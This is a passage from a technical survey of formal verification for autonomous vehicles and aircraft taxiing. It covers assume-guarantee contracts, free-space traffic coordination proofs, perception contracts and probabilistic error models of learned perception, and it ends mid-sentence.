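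During the check, an environment model supplies the agent's beliefs. The most cautious model allows any combination of beliefs at any time. For a cruise control agent with four possible beliefs (it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, the driver is accelerating), this means 16 combinations at every step. Dennis and colleagues reduced these to ten by assuming that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe.

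| Environment model | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of beliefs | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| With assumptions about the driver | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The drawback of this saving is that the result depends on the assumptions. The original program could override a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. When the researchers removed this feature, the program still passed the check with the assumptions but failed without them. They then ran it in a motorway simulation with a driver who accelerated at will, and a monitor built from the same assumptions reported the violation.

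A verified agent can still cause a crash if the camera misses an obstacle, because the agent will keep driving without violating its stopping requirement. Verifying the agent separates mistakes in decisions from mistakes in perception, but it does not reduce the errors of a learned detector.

Dennis and colleagues prove properties of a complete machine by combining the properties of its agents with those of its other components. Their example is a search-and-rescue rover with a heat sensor, a route planner and two agents, one that chooses targets and one that carries out routes. Each component has a contract in first-order logic. The first agent's contract guarantees that it selects the charging station when the rover needs to recharge, and otherwise the location with the strongest heat signal. The planner's contract guarantees that every route it proposes contains the current target. They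 proved properties of the agents with AJPF, and of the planner with Event-B, a method for modelling algorithms and proving their properties.

They derived from the contracts that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover will eventually plan a route to the charger, or no such route exists. The last part of the printed formula is reversed, so the formula is true whenever the planner has any route at all. This is probably a misprint, but a tool would still prove that version. The contract covers any set of locations, but AJPF checked the agent only for specific positions written into the environment model, so a rover sent to a different site would need a new check.

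## Proofs that independently driven vehicles are safe together

A proof about a single controller models all other traffic as part of the environment. When every car has its own controller, each car is part of the others' environment, so the proof about car A assumes that car B behaves well, and the proof about car B assumes the same of car A.

### How time breaks the circle

Suppose A and B drive side by side. A's contract guarantees that A stays in its lane if B stays in its own, and B's contract is the mirror image. It seems to follow that both cars stay in their lanes:

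$$\frac{G_B \Rightarrow G_A \qquad G_A \Rightarrow G_B}{G_A \wedge G_B}$$

This rule is wrong. If both cars swerve at the same moment, both assumptions are false, so both cars satisfy their contracts and still collide. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives the general counterexample, in which two systems may do anything at all and each has the same property as its assumption and its guarantee. Each contract is then "if the property holds, the property holds", which is always true, so both systems satisfy their contracts even though nothing makes the property hold.

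In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport proposed a stronger contract, in which the guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. For A, this means that if B has stayed in its lane through step $n$, A stays in its lane through step $n+1$. Both cars start in their lanes, and if both have stayed there through step $n$, their contracts keep them there through step $n+1$. By induction, neither car ever leaves its lane, so they don't collide. To meet its contract, A must choose each move using only what B has already done.

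The same step fails for liveness. Suppose A and B face each other across a narrow bridge, and each guarantees to cross eventually if the other eventually crosses. Both could wait forever without breaking their contracts, because each car's assumption would be false. Making the guarantee last one step longer doesn't help. The induction has to rule out a first moment of failure, and there isn't one, because a car that hasn't crossed by step $n$ might still cross later.

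McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives a rule that does work for liveness. *The circular compositional proof* applies it to a processor whose instructions wait for each other's results. To prove that the inputs of an instruction at time $t$ eventually arrive, one assumes only that results up to time $t-1$ do. The equivalent on the bridge is for cars to cross in order of arrival. A car that arrives at time $t$ eventually crosses if every car that arrived earlier does, and the first car doesn't have to wait. The designers have to build this order into the system, because each car's guarantee that it will eventually cross doesn't create one.

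### A coordinator that allots road space

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) uses a central program, the Runtime, instead of contracts between vehicles. The Runtime tracks the position, speed and route of every vehicle. In each cycle, it allots every vehicle a *free space*, a stretch of its route with no obstacles. The vehicle moves within this space and reports its new position before the next cycle begins.

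Let $f$ be the length of a vehicle's free space, $v$ its speed, and $B(v)$ the distance it needs to stop. During a cycle, the vehicle travels a distance $\delta$ and ends at speed $v'$.

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | it can stop within its free space: $B(v) \le f$ | it still can after moving: $\delta + B(v') \le f$ |
| Runtime | every vehicle stayed in its free space, and the unused remainders do not cross | each new space is at least as long as the remainder, and the new spaces do not cross |

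Together, the two contracts preserve the inductive invariant that every vehicle can stop within its free space and no two free spaces overlap, so collisions are impossible. The vehicles rely on what the Runtime did before they moved, and the Runtime relies on the move they have just made, so each assumption is about a step that has already happened. The proof holds for any number of vehicles.

The paper illustrates the vehicle's part with one-second cycles, braking at 3.4 m/s² and acceleration of 2.5 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s then needs 58.8 m to stop. To hold its speed for another second, it needs 78.8 m of free space, which is the 20 m it covers in that second plus the 58.8 m to stop. To accelerate for that second instead, it needs 95.7 m. If it has less than 78.8 m, it brakes.

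Traffic rules are encoded as limits on the free space. A stop sign ends the free space at the sign. A speed limit $V$ caps the length of the free space at $B(V)$, because a car that can stop within $B(V)$ cannot be going faster than $V$. For a limit of 50 km/h, the cap is 28.4 m. The Runtime computes every limit that applies to a vehicle and uses the nearest.

The cap limits the speed a car can hold, and longer cycles lower that limit. To hold its speed, a car must fit both the distance it travels in the coming cycle and its braking distance within the 28.4 m. In a 50 km/h zone, it can hold at most 39 km/h with one-second cycles and 49 km/h with ten cycles per second.

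The proof that cars obey traffic rules does not cover every rule. Bozga and Sifakis exclude traffic lights because these need further assumptions about timing and crossing vehicles. The general theorem also applies only to rules whose speed conditions are upper limits. This excludes one of the give-way rules for merging, which applies when the other car is going too fast to stop. The free spaces still can't cross at a merge, because the proof treats merges as a separate case.

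None of this guarantees that vehicles make progress. Cars can obey every rule and still fill a roundabout so that none can leave or enter. Bozga and Sifakis add separate contracts for progress. A vehicle with enough free space must move, and if all vehicles have stopped, the Runtime must find enough space for at least one. The Runtime can do this by limiting the number of vehicles on every loop of road. For example, suppose a roundabout has four junctions joined by 20 m stretches, and each car needs 7 m. One car can block each junction and two can fill each stretch, so twelve cars block the ring and the Runtime must admit at most eleven. The theorem guarantees only that some vehicle is always moving, so a particular car may still wait forever.

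Every vehicle has to report to the Runtime and obey it. The operator of a port or a mine could arrange that, but nobody can arrange it for a public road.

### Driving without a coordinator

*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) removes the Runtime and has each vehicle work out its own free space from what it can see.

The map is a *metric graph*, a network of points joined by road segments with known lengths. Positions are distances along a segment, and the distance between two positions is the length of the shortest route between them. Segments that cross or end at the same point belong to one junction. A vehicle's *visibility zone* extends a certain distance ahead on its route and a certain distance along each road that meets the route. The vehicle can't see outside this zone, so the model assumes the worst. It places an imaginary vehicle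 at the limit of the view ahead. On each side road where no real vehicle is in view, it places another at the limit of the view, approaching at the speed limit.

A *driving configuration* consists of the state of one vehicle (the *ego vehicle*), the obstacles ahead on its route, and the nearest vehicle arriving on each road that meets the route. There are three types. In a road configuration, no junction is in view. In a merging configuration, the route joins a road or lane whose traffic has priority. In a crossing configuration, the route passes through a junction. Overtaking counts as two merges, one out of the lane and one back in.

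All the policies are based on one operation, driving as fast as possible while remaining able to stop at a given point. On an open road, that point is the current position of the vehicle in front. At a junction, the policy has a cautious phase, in which the ego vehicle remains able to stop before the junction, and a progress phase, in which it goes through.

| Configuration | Cautious phase | Condition for going through |
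|---|---|---|
| Merging or crossing at a yield sign | able to stop at the sign | the arriving vehicle will still have room to brake once ego is through |
| Crossing at traffic lights | able to stop at the light | the light is green, ego can reach it within the yellow time and clear the junction before cross traffic gets a green light, and the junction is empty |
| Crossing at an all-way stop | stop at the sign | the junction is empty and ego stopped before the others now waiting |

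The traffic-light policy rarely forces a car to slow down for a green light. At 50 km/h, the car needs 28.4 m to stop and covers 41.7 m during a three-second yellow phase, so it can commit to crossing well before it would have to brake.

Because the vehicle behind follows the current position of the vehicle in front, the proof needs no limit on how hard the front vehicle can brake, unlike the proof in the earlier example of one car following another. This requires a long gap, which at 20 m/s is 59 m, or nearly three seconds of driving.

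### One crossing in numbers

The condition for crossing at a yield sign is

$$V_a \cdot t + B(V_a) \le d_a,$$

where $d_a$ is the arriving vehicle's distance from the crossing point, $V_a$ is the speed limit on its road, and $t$ is the time ego needs to clear the area where the routes conflict. The ego vehicle predicts $t$ by simulating its own policy.

Suppose ego is standing at the sign, the far side of the conflict area is 12 m away, and the road beyond is open. Ego accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and updates its commands every 0.2 s, so it clears the area after 3.2 s. The speed limit on the main road is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so an arriving car covers at most 44.4 m in that time. The car needs another 28.4 m to stop, so ego may go if the car is at least 72.8 m away.

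If the arriving car is 80 m away, the ego vehicle goes. When the ego vehicle leaves the area, the arriving car is still at least 35.6 m from the crossing point and could stop with 7 m to spare.

A car that is already moving needs a smaller gap. At 8 m/s and 10 m before the sign, the ego car can still barely stop, since it needs 9.4 m. If it continues instead, it would clear the area in 2.2 s, so the required distance falls to about 59 m.

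With the same numbers, a safe policy can fail to make progress. Suppose a hedge limits the view along the main road to 60 m. The policy must then always assume that a car is 60 m away and approaching at 50 km/h. A moving ego vehicle can cross, but one that has stopped at the sign needs 72.8 m and will wait there forever. A human driver would edge forward to see past the hedge, but the policy doesn't allow this because its cautious phase ends at the sign.

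### Why the policies are safe together

In the 2024 proof, a configuration is safe if the ego vehicle can stop within its free space and, once it is in the progress phase, the condition for going through still holds. If all configurations are safe at one moment, no two free spaces overlap. Every vehicle then moves within its own free space during the next step, so none enters another's. Each vehicle can therefore still stop at the end of the step, and all configurations are safe again. The only fact the proof uses about the other vehicles is that they are safe at the start of the step. This is the same one-step structure as in Abadi and Lamport's contracts.

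The proof also has to cover changes of policy. It requires stretches of ordinary road between junctions, so that a car always follows the road policy just before and just after a junction. When the car switches to the junction policy, it starts in the cautious phase and can already stop before the junction. When it switches back, it only needs to be able to stop behind the vehicle in front. The resulting theorem covers any number of vehicles and any map that meets a few conditions. If all vehicles start in safe configurations, they never collide and they obey the rules in the model. The theorem does not cover whether vehicles make progress.

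Bozga and Sifakis call these conditions mild. Speed limits must not rise on the way to a junction, which is easy to check on a map. The control period must be short, about 0.2 s if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h. But they also require that the limit of a vehicle's view never moves back towards it, which no engineer can guarantee. A car at 90 km/h needs 92 m to stop. If it can see 100 m ahead and then enters fog that cuts its view to 60 m, it can no longer stop within the distance it can see, and the policy has no valid command.

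### Testing the assumptions

**The proofs assume that perception is correct.** A separate module supplies an annotated map with every obstacle in the right place. The policies require fairly little perception data, because at a yield sign ego uses only the arriving car's position and assumes that the car is travelling at the speed limit. Its actual speed would be harder to measure. If the position error is bounded, ego can allow for it with a larger margin, as the wall-following drone did. For example, if distances may be wrong by 5 m, ego should wait for a gap of 77.8 m. No finite margin can compensate for an object that is missing from the map. If perception overlooks a car 40 m away, that car reaches the crossing point after 2.9 s, while ego is still in the conflict area.

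The proof assumes that the other vehicles obey the traffic rules. The braking distance in the crossing condition gives some protection against speeding. A car arriving from the minimum distance of 72.8 m would have to drive at about 82 km/h, without braking, to reach the crossing point as ego leaves. There is no comparable margin against a car that runs a red light. The proof also assumes that vehicles never move backwards along their routes, so it does not cover a van reversing out of a driveway.

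**Braking and acceleration are known.** The function $B$ can have almost any shape as long as it rises with speed, so engineers can build a driver's reaction time into it. But ego needs this function for other cars too. On snow that limits braking to 2 m/s², the arriving car needs 48.2 m to stop instead of 28.4 m, and the required gap at the sign grows to 92.6 m even if ego's acceleration is unchanged. A lorry with worn brakes looks the same from outside as one with good brakes, so a real system would have to use a pessimistic value for every vehicle and would wait longer at every junction.

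Bozga and Sifakis name the completeness of their configuration types as a problem their approach has to solve, but they support it with an informal analysis of what a vehicle meets on a journey, not a proof. They leave U-turns and parking for later work. Obstacles in the model are vehicles or signals, so it does not include a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Traffic lights are red, yellow or green, and the model has no configuration for one that has lost power.

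A less obvious gap is that the paper gives a policy for lane changes, but its safety proof covers yield signs, traffic lights and all-way stops. The policy checks the vehicles in ego's lane and in the lane it would enter, so on a three-lane road, cars in the two outer lanes could each find the middle lane clear and move into it at the same time. This is the circular swerve from the start of the section, and a complete proof would need a rule for which car goes first.

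### When another vehicle breaks a rule

The 2024 paper uses a principle called *rights-based responsibility*. The traffic rules give each vehicle a right to a certain space, and the vehicle is responsible for driving safely inside it. If a car runs a red light and hits ego in the junction, that car is responsible because it left the space it had a right to, and ego has still done all that its policy requires.

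If the theorem's conditions held and a collision happened anyway, at least one vehicle broke its policy, and the recorded positions and speeds should show which one. This could help an investigator, but it does less for the passengers, because ego's policy does not require it to swerve or to expect a violation, although a defensive driver would do both. As a partial exception, ego may enter a junction with traffic lights only if no other vehicle is inside it, which protects a car stranded there.

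A single violation also ends the guarantee for law-abiding cars nearby. If a driver cuts in so close that the car behind can no longer stop within its free space, the theorem applies again only once that car has restored the gap. The next car back still has room to brake if it keeps its full distance, but the proof doesn't cover what happens before the gap is restored.

Responsibility in this sense is a division of duties between vehicles. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that moral and legal responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and operate a machine, because punishment means nothing to the machine itself. On this view, when a car is at fault in the model, a company or a human driver is responsible, but the model provides no way to choose between the car's maker, its operator and the supplier of its sensors.

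### Modular and end-to-end driving

These proofs need a car with a perception module that produces a map and a separate policy that people can read. An *end-to-end* system instead uses a single learned model to turn sensor data into a trajectory. Bozga and Sifakis argue that such systems can't offer the necessary guarantees, because their decisions are hard to explain and they sometimes fail in strange ways. End-to-end systems also have no internal point where a contract could be attached.

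They concede that end-to-end systems are simpler and cheaper to develop, and that a modular system can lose information between its parts and compound their errors. For example, when a child is staring at a ball across the road, an annotated map gives the planner only the child's position and speed. An end-to-end model could in principle also use the fact that the child is staring at the ball. In 2024 they considered neither approach satisfactory.

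A builder of end-to-end systems could reasonably object that the theorem assumes correct perception, which is the hardest part of driving, and that the perception module in a modular car is usually a neural network too. On this view, both designs depend on statistical evidence about learned components, so the car with the better safety record should be preferred, whatever its internal structure. This objection is strong against the claim that a modular car is provably safe, but weaker against the more modest claim that modular design reduces what has to be shown statistically. Once the policies are proved, engineers still have to show that the map is right, which they can test directly against measured positions, whereas for an end-to-end car they have to show that it drives safely in all traffic.

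The two designs are also easier to combine than the argument implies. The 2022 vehicle contract restricts only the relation between free space and speed, and Bozga and Sifakis note that how a vehicle meets it is irrelevant. A learned driver could propose an acceleration, and a few lines of code could replace it with braking whenever $\delta + B(v')$ would exceed $f$. The code still needs a trustworthy value of $f$, which again comes from perception.

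*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes a middle course of this kind. It pairs the learned driving model TransFuser++ with a separate safety layer in the simulator CARLA. In another simulator, nuPlan, the safety layer passes verified constraints, such as the locations of obstacles, to the planner, which can then reroute around them. The CARLA tests use a parked obstacle in clear daylight with no other traffic. This setup suits controlled fault injection, but it leaves out the interaction between moving vehicles that the proofs in this section address.

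In his September 2026 article, Sifakis is sceptical of safety filters that look only one step ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from a parked lorry, can stop with about a metre to spare if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². A filter that checks only for a crash within the next second would let the car hold its speed. One second later the lorry is 40 m away and the car can no longer brake in time. The objection doesn't apply to a filter that checks the vehicle contract. That filter would not allow the car to hold its speed, because the 20 m travelled in the next second plus the 58.8 m needed to stop is more than 60 m. Sifakis allows for this, since he criticises filters that are not part of the method that generates the plan.

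He proposes a modular agent that combines learned perception with symbolic reasoning about goals and rules, built around an explicit store of knowledge. He says the car industry adopted end-to-end systems very early, and he sees growing interest in moving towards modular ones. That order is doubtful, because the modular systems cited in his 2024 paper with Bozga, Autoware and Apollo, have documentation from 2017 and 2018, while the end-to-end systems it cites come from papers of 2022 and 2023. His argument from reliability is stronger. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of around $10^{-8}$ per hour, and he argues that learned components alone can't guarantee that.

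Sifakis also writes in the article that comprehensive formal validation of groups of vehicles is not yet possible, and that such groups can deadlock even if every vehicle is safe by itself. His example is a fleet of robotaxis that blocked an intersection for hours, for which he cites press coverage of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. He blames the jam on each car optimising its own route, which left no single car able to resolve it. The 2024 theorem would not have ruled this out, because stationary cars that block each other have not collided.

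## Probabilistic models of learned perception built from data

The traffic proofs assume that perception places every obstacle correctly on the map. For a network that reads camera images, this assumption has no formal statement that could be proved. An engineer would first have to define which images show, say, an aircraft left of a taxiway's centre line, and the same position produces different images at dusk, in rain, with worn paint or through a dirty lens. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that engineers can only test this part of a safety argument.

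An early proposal by Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, considered a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. They suggested grouping similar training images and using a solver to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a certain distance of each group's centre. For a drone's collision-avoidance network, they had proved this for 125 regions and ruled out particular wrong labels in 52 more, but that network has only five numerical inputs. For camera images, these regions would cover only images close to ones already collected, and the car would need a fail-safe response to everything else.

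The more successful workaround removes images from the proof. In *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Hsieh (2023) treats the camera and the network as a single component that takes the true position as input and outputs an estimated one. An error is then the difference between two numbers. Engineers can replace the component with a small model of its errors and verify the rest of the system against that model. They still have to measure how well the model fits the real camera and network.

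### What a taxiing aircraft needs from its camera

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

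Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, model the controller and the aircraft's motion and let the perception network output anything. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. The coarsest model divides position into three zones (left, centre, right) and heading into three.

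If the aircraft is at least 2.7 m right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible outputs lead to a left turn, so the network may give any of them, including "centre, pointing right", which is wrong but harmless. The derived requirement is therefore weaker than requiring accurate outputs, and it is specific enough for developers to test.

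The algorithm can also express the assumption in terms of the network's outputs alone, so that it can be used as a monitor during operation. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of controller and aircraft. With 101 position zones, it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. Both state counts match the number of situations the model aircraft can reach. The monitor is small because the starting position is known and every command has exactly one result, so it can calculate the true position from the commands. Because a real aircraft meets gusts and slippery patches, its monitor would have to track a set of possible positions and would reject more outputs.

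With the monitor in place, the model never becomes unsafe, because the system aborts as soon as an output would lead to a dangerous command. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network.

### A model built from counted errors

The weakest assumption ignores how often errors occur. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the researchers instead count TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images whose true positions are known. The result is a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each true value leads to each output. This is the one for heading:

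| True heading | Output "left" | Output "straight" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network outputs "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675 and "left" with probability 0.304. The researchers put these probabilities into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The chain's size depends on the number of possible outputs, not on the number of parameters in the network.

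For example, suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network gets both position and heading right with probability 0.842 × 0.675 = 57%. Some wrong pairs of outputs also lead to "go straight", so the aircraft holds its course with probability 61%, turns right with probability 27% and turns left with probability 12%. In the model, a right turn takes the aircraft into the next zone, pointing right. Another right turn would break the heading limit, and the network's errors cause one with probability 3.7%. The aircraft therefore breaks the limit within two decisions in about 1% of runs.

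The model checker PRISM does this calculation for 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects an image if certain neurons show a pattern associated with large errors. The guard accepts 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those is 76%, compared with 70% on all images. If the guard rejects too many images in a row, the system aborts.

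The counts give only estimates of the true error rates, but the model treats them as exact. For example, the zero in the table becomes a probability of zero, although a true error rate of one in 700 could still produce no errors in 2,101 images. The researchers tried to compute confidence intervals for the final result, but the calculation took over two hours for more than four steps.

### Perception contracts

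Astorga and colleagues don't use probabilities. Their *perception contract* specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state. With $p$ for the true state, $\hat p$ for the estimate, $g$ for the controller and $f$ for one step of the vehicle's motion, the condition is, in simplified form,

$$PC(p,\hat p)\;\wedge\;Inv(p)\;\Rightarrow\;Inv\bigl(f(p,\,g(\hat p))\bigr).$$

An estimate may therefore be wrong as long as the resulting command preserves the invariant. If the model of the vehicle and road covers the real ones, and perception always meets the contract, the vehicle is safe.

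The main case study is a simulated electric car that follows a 4 m wide lane at about 2.8 m/s. Its invariant requires that a combined measure of distance from the centre line and heading error never increases. When the car is 1.2 m left of the line and parallel to it, any estimate that makes the controller steer right is acceptable. The heading estimate can be wrong by almost 11 degrees if the distance estimate is correct, and the distance estimate can be 1 m too small if the heading estimate is correct.

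When the car is 10 cm left of the line, an error of 11 cm puts its estimated position on the other side, and the controller steers the wrong way. Hardly any network could meet a contract that rules out such errors. The invariant was therefore relaxed to let the measure increase near the centre, up to a value that corresponds to about 1 m.

An algorithm generates the contracts automatically. It fits a decision tree to measured pairs of true and estimated values, and a constraint solver looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. The algorithm adds this pair as a negative example and repeats the process. Using 24,144 images and allowing the car's speed to vary between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, it found contracts for all 40 regions of position and heading. In some cases the solver returned only false counterexamples, and the researchers accepted the contract but acknowledge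 that this is not strictly a proof.

A contract can exist even if the network violates it. In 10 of the 40 regions, some training images led to unsafe commands, for example when the car was near the edge of the lane and facing away from the centre, and the contracts there include only the harmless errors. On 800 further simulated drives, contracts for the relaxed invariant correctly separated safe from unsafe estimates in 99.9% of cases in the safe regions, but only 80% to 89% in the others.

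Checking a contract during a drive can reveal errors that were harmless at the time. In one image, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road. The car was moving slowly enough to preserve the invariant, but the same error at a higher speed would have violated it. This check requires the car's true position, so engineers can do it only where other sensors measure that position accurately.

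Later work looks for the conditions under which a contract holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and finds that a low sun can make the system unsafe. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from invariants to stability, and uses it to find the range of lighting and other conditions in which a landing system works.

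Other researchers reverse the contract so that a vehicle can use it without knowing its true position. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a function that maps an estimate to its likely error, so the controller can allow for that error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract to infer which true states are compatible with an observation, and corrects the estimate by combining this with a risk assessment.

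### Port assumptions

Hsieh's thesis applies the same division of labour to groups of robots. In it, a *port* is the interface through which a coordination program commands a vehicle, whereas a port in BIP is a named action. A *port assumption* limits where the vehicle may go while it carries out a command. For instance, a drone sent to a delivery point might have to stay inside a corridor.

The safety argument has four parts:

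1. The coordination program preserves an invariant.
2. The model of the vehicles and their surroundings preserves it too.
3. The invariant implies safety.
4. The model includes everything the real vehicles can do.

Hsieh proves the first three and tests the last one on simulated runs, and from these he derives collision avoidance for a delivery system with ground vehicles and drones. He uses similar reasoning for air traffic, where each aircraft must stay inside a reserved volume of airspace. Adding a new type of drone requires new tests against its port assumption but no new coordination proof.

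Port assumptions are about motion. For perception, Hsieh uses *approximate abstractions*, which describe the tolerable errors with simple shapes such as spheres. Astorga and colleagues found that these took 5 seconds per region to compute, compared with more than 90 for their own contracts. But in regions where some images were unsafe, the shapes covered only about half of the tolerable errors.

### Separate models for bright and dark

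A single confusion matrix averages over all conditions in the data, which can be misleading. Watson and colleagues show that TaxiNet's heading estimate is correct for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft is on the centre line and points straight ahead, TaxiNet gives the correct output for 964 bright images and "pointing left" for 44. In the dark, this error is more common than the correct output, with 621 cases against 499.

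They therefore build a separate error model for each condition. A *scenario* is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, which is 20 for the aircraft. PRISM reduces each scenario to a summary $(A, b)$, where $b$ gives the probability of failure from each starting state and $A$ gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

$$(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1b_2),$$

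because the system either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the summaries for the aircraft took 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them afterwards takes almost no time.

The table shows the worst-case probability of failure over two scenarios, assuming the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting straight and on the line.

| Light | Probability of failure |
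|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one averaged model | 30.7% |

The averaged model puts the system's danger at ten times its true level in good light and a little over half its true level in the dark.

#### When the order of conditions is unknown

A designer usually can't predict the order in which conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues write $\{\phi\}\,C\,\{\psi\}\,\{\epsilon\}$ for the following statement: if the probabilities of the starting states satisfy $\phi$, then scenario $C$ causes a failure with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the runs that survive satisfy $\psi$. Their *acceleration rule* is

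$$\frac{\{\phi\}\,C_1\,\{\phi\}\,\{\epsilon\}\quad\cdots\quad\{\phi\}\,C_m\,\{\phi\}\,\{\epsilon\}}{\{\phi\}\,(C_1\,|\cdots|\,C_m)^k\,\{\phi\}\,\{1-(1-\epsilon)^k\}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is an invariant about probabilities. If every scenario preserves $\phi$ and fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, then any sequence of $k$ scenarios fails with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$.

The paper's small example has two safe states. The probability of failure is 0.2 from the first and 0.1 from the second, and $\phi$ caps the probability of each state at 0.7. The worst case puts 0.7 on the first state, which gives $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.17$. The paper mistakenly gives 0.15 as a valid bound. With 0.17, the rule bounds the probability of failure over ten scenarios at 84.5%. Direct calculation from the worst starting point gives 80%, so the rule loses some precision.

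The rule's conditions provably hold with $\epsilon = 0.306$ for the aircraft in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios. The bound is 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. It also requires a better start than the table's figures do, since the table's 55.1% for two dark scenarios exceeds the 52% bound. For bright scenarios alone, a suitable start gives $\epsilon = 0.01$.

The other case study is a simplified F1/10 racing car that moves on a grid, and the conditions are the types of track segment. A network estimates the car's state from 21 laser distance measurements. Four right turns have a worst-case failure probability of 6.9% from a good start, compared with 33.8% for four left turns, so the designers would know to work on left turns. On a track with only straight sections, the failure probability from a suitable start is zero for any length.

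The acceleration rule gives $\epsilon = 0.13$ for any mixture of right turns and straight sections, so the bound for four segments is 43%, far above the 6.9% for four right turns. Adding left turns raises $\epsilon$ to 0.74, and the bound reaches 93% after two segments. The model also assumes that the car always knows which type of segment it is in, whereas Ivanov and colleagues' proof for a similar car allowed for the car misidentifying the segment type.

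Watson and colleagues warn against taking the error probabilities literally, because the models are so coarse. The rule also covers only bright and dark conditions in "any order", with changes allowed only between 20-step scenarios, so it doesn't apply to gradual changes such as a sunset.

### Errors that persist

All these Markov chains sample the error independently at each step, given the current state and condition. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a network that errs on one will often err on the next.

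Suppose a network misreads 5% of images and the vehicle can survive two misreadings in a row but not three. If errors are independent, the probability that three particular images in a row are all misread is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125.$$

If an error instead persists to the next image with probability 0.8, it is

$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.032,$$

which is 256 times higher. The overall error rate can still be 5%, provided that a new error follows a correct reading only about 1% of the time. Both networks would then have the same confusion matrix. Over 1,000 images, one would produce about 0.12 runs of three or more errors, and the other about 6.4.

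Persistent errors matter in the taxiing example too. The first wrong turn to the right usually happens because the network outputs "left" when the aircraft points straight ahead. If a shadow on the taxiway causes this error, and the output stays "left" with probability 0.8 after the aircraft has turned, the probability of breaking the heading limit within two decisions rises from 1% to about 7%. Persistence also affects the run-time guard. If it rejected images independently, the probability of three rejections in a row would be 0.6%, but in fog it could reject every image.

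Separating bright from dark scenarios removes one common cause of persistent errors, but the model still treats errors within a dark scenario as independent. An engineer can add a variable that records whether the last output was wrong and use different probabilities in each case. Measuring those probabilities requires recorded image sequences, because a shuffled test set doesn't show what follows an error. A perception contract avoids the problem if every estimate meets it, since it limits each error separately. If some estimates violate the contract, whether the violations occur in runs matters again.

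### New places and new networks

The measured probabilities apply only if the test images represent those the camera will take in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. An airport with different markings or a scratched lens would break this assumption.

Even a representative dataset can have too few samples from the positions where mistakes are most dangerous. TaxiNet's test set has 4,084 images from the central zone, but only 398 from the far left and 629 from the far right, where one wrong turn can take the aircraft off the taxiway. The network is also least accurate in these outer zones, correctly identifying the zone in 25% of far-left images and 36% of far-right images, compared with 84% in the centre.

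Retraining changes the probabilities, so engineers have to run the test images through the new network and rebuild the matrix, even if accuracy has improved. This is quick if they have kept labelled images. Suppose retraining increases the number of correct outputs for "straight" from 4,748 to 5,200, with fewer false outputs of "left", but also increases the number of aircraft pointing right that the network reads as pointing left from 211 to 600, with fewer correct outputs. Overall heading accuracy rises from 70.0% to 70.6%, but the probability of breaking the heading limit within two decisions more than doubles, from 1.0% to 2.2%.

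## Combining proofs, simulation tests and supplier assumptions

An engineer who has to approve the braking car has several kinds of evidence. The control system's code is short enough for a proof, and the makers of the radar and the laser supply specifications. The camera network has neither a proof nor a specification, so someone has to test it. ScenicProver, the tool for which Vin and colleagues devised this example (November 2025, since revised), combines all of this into one statement that the car keeps its distance in at least a certain share of runs, with a certain confidence. A regulator might ask for a statement in this form.

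### Evidence as a bound with a confidence

A ScenicProver component can be readable code or an opaque program, as long as the tool can run it. A Scenic program, a simulator and the car's components define a probability distribution $\mathcal{T}$ over runs. Each run either satisfies or violates a contract $C = (A, G)$.

Every piece of evidence has to supply a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a run satisfies the contract, and a confidence $c$:

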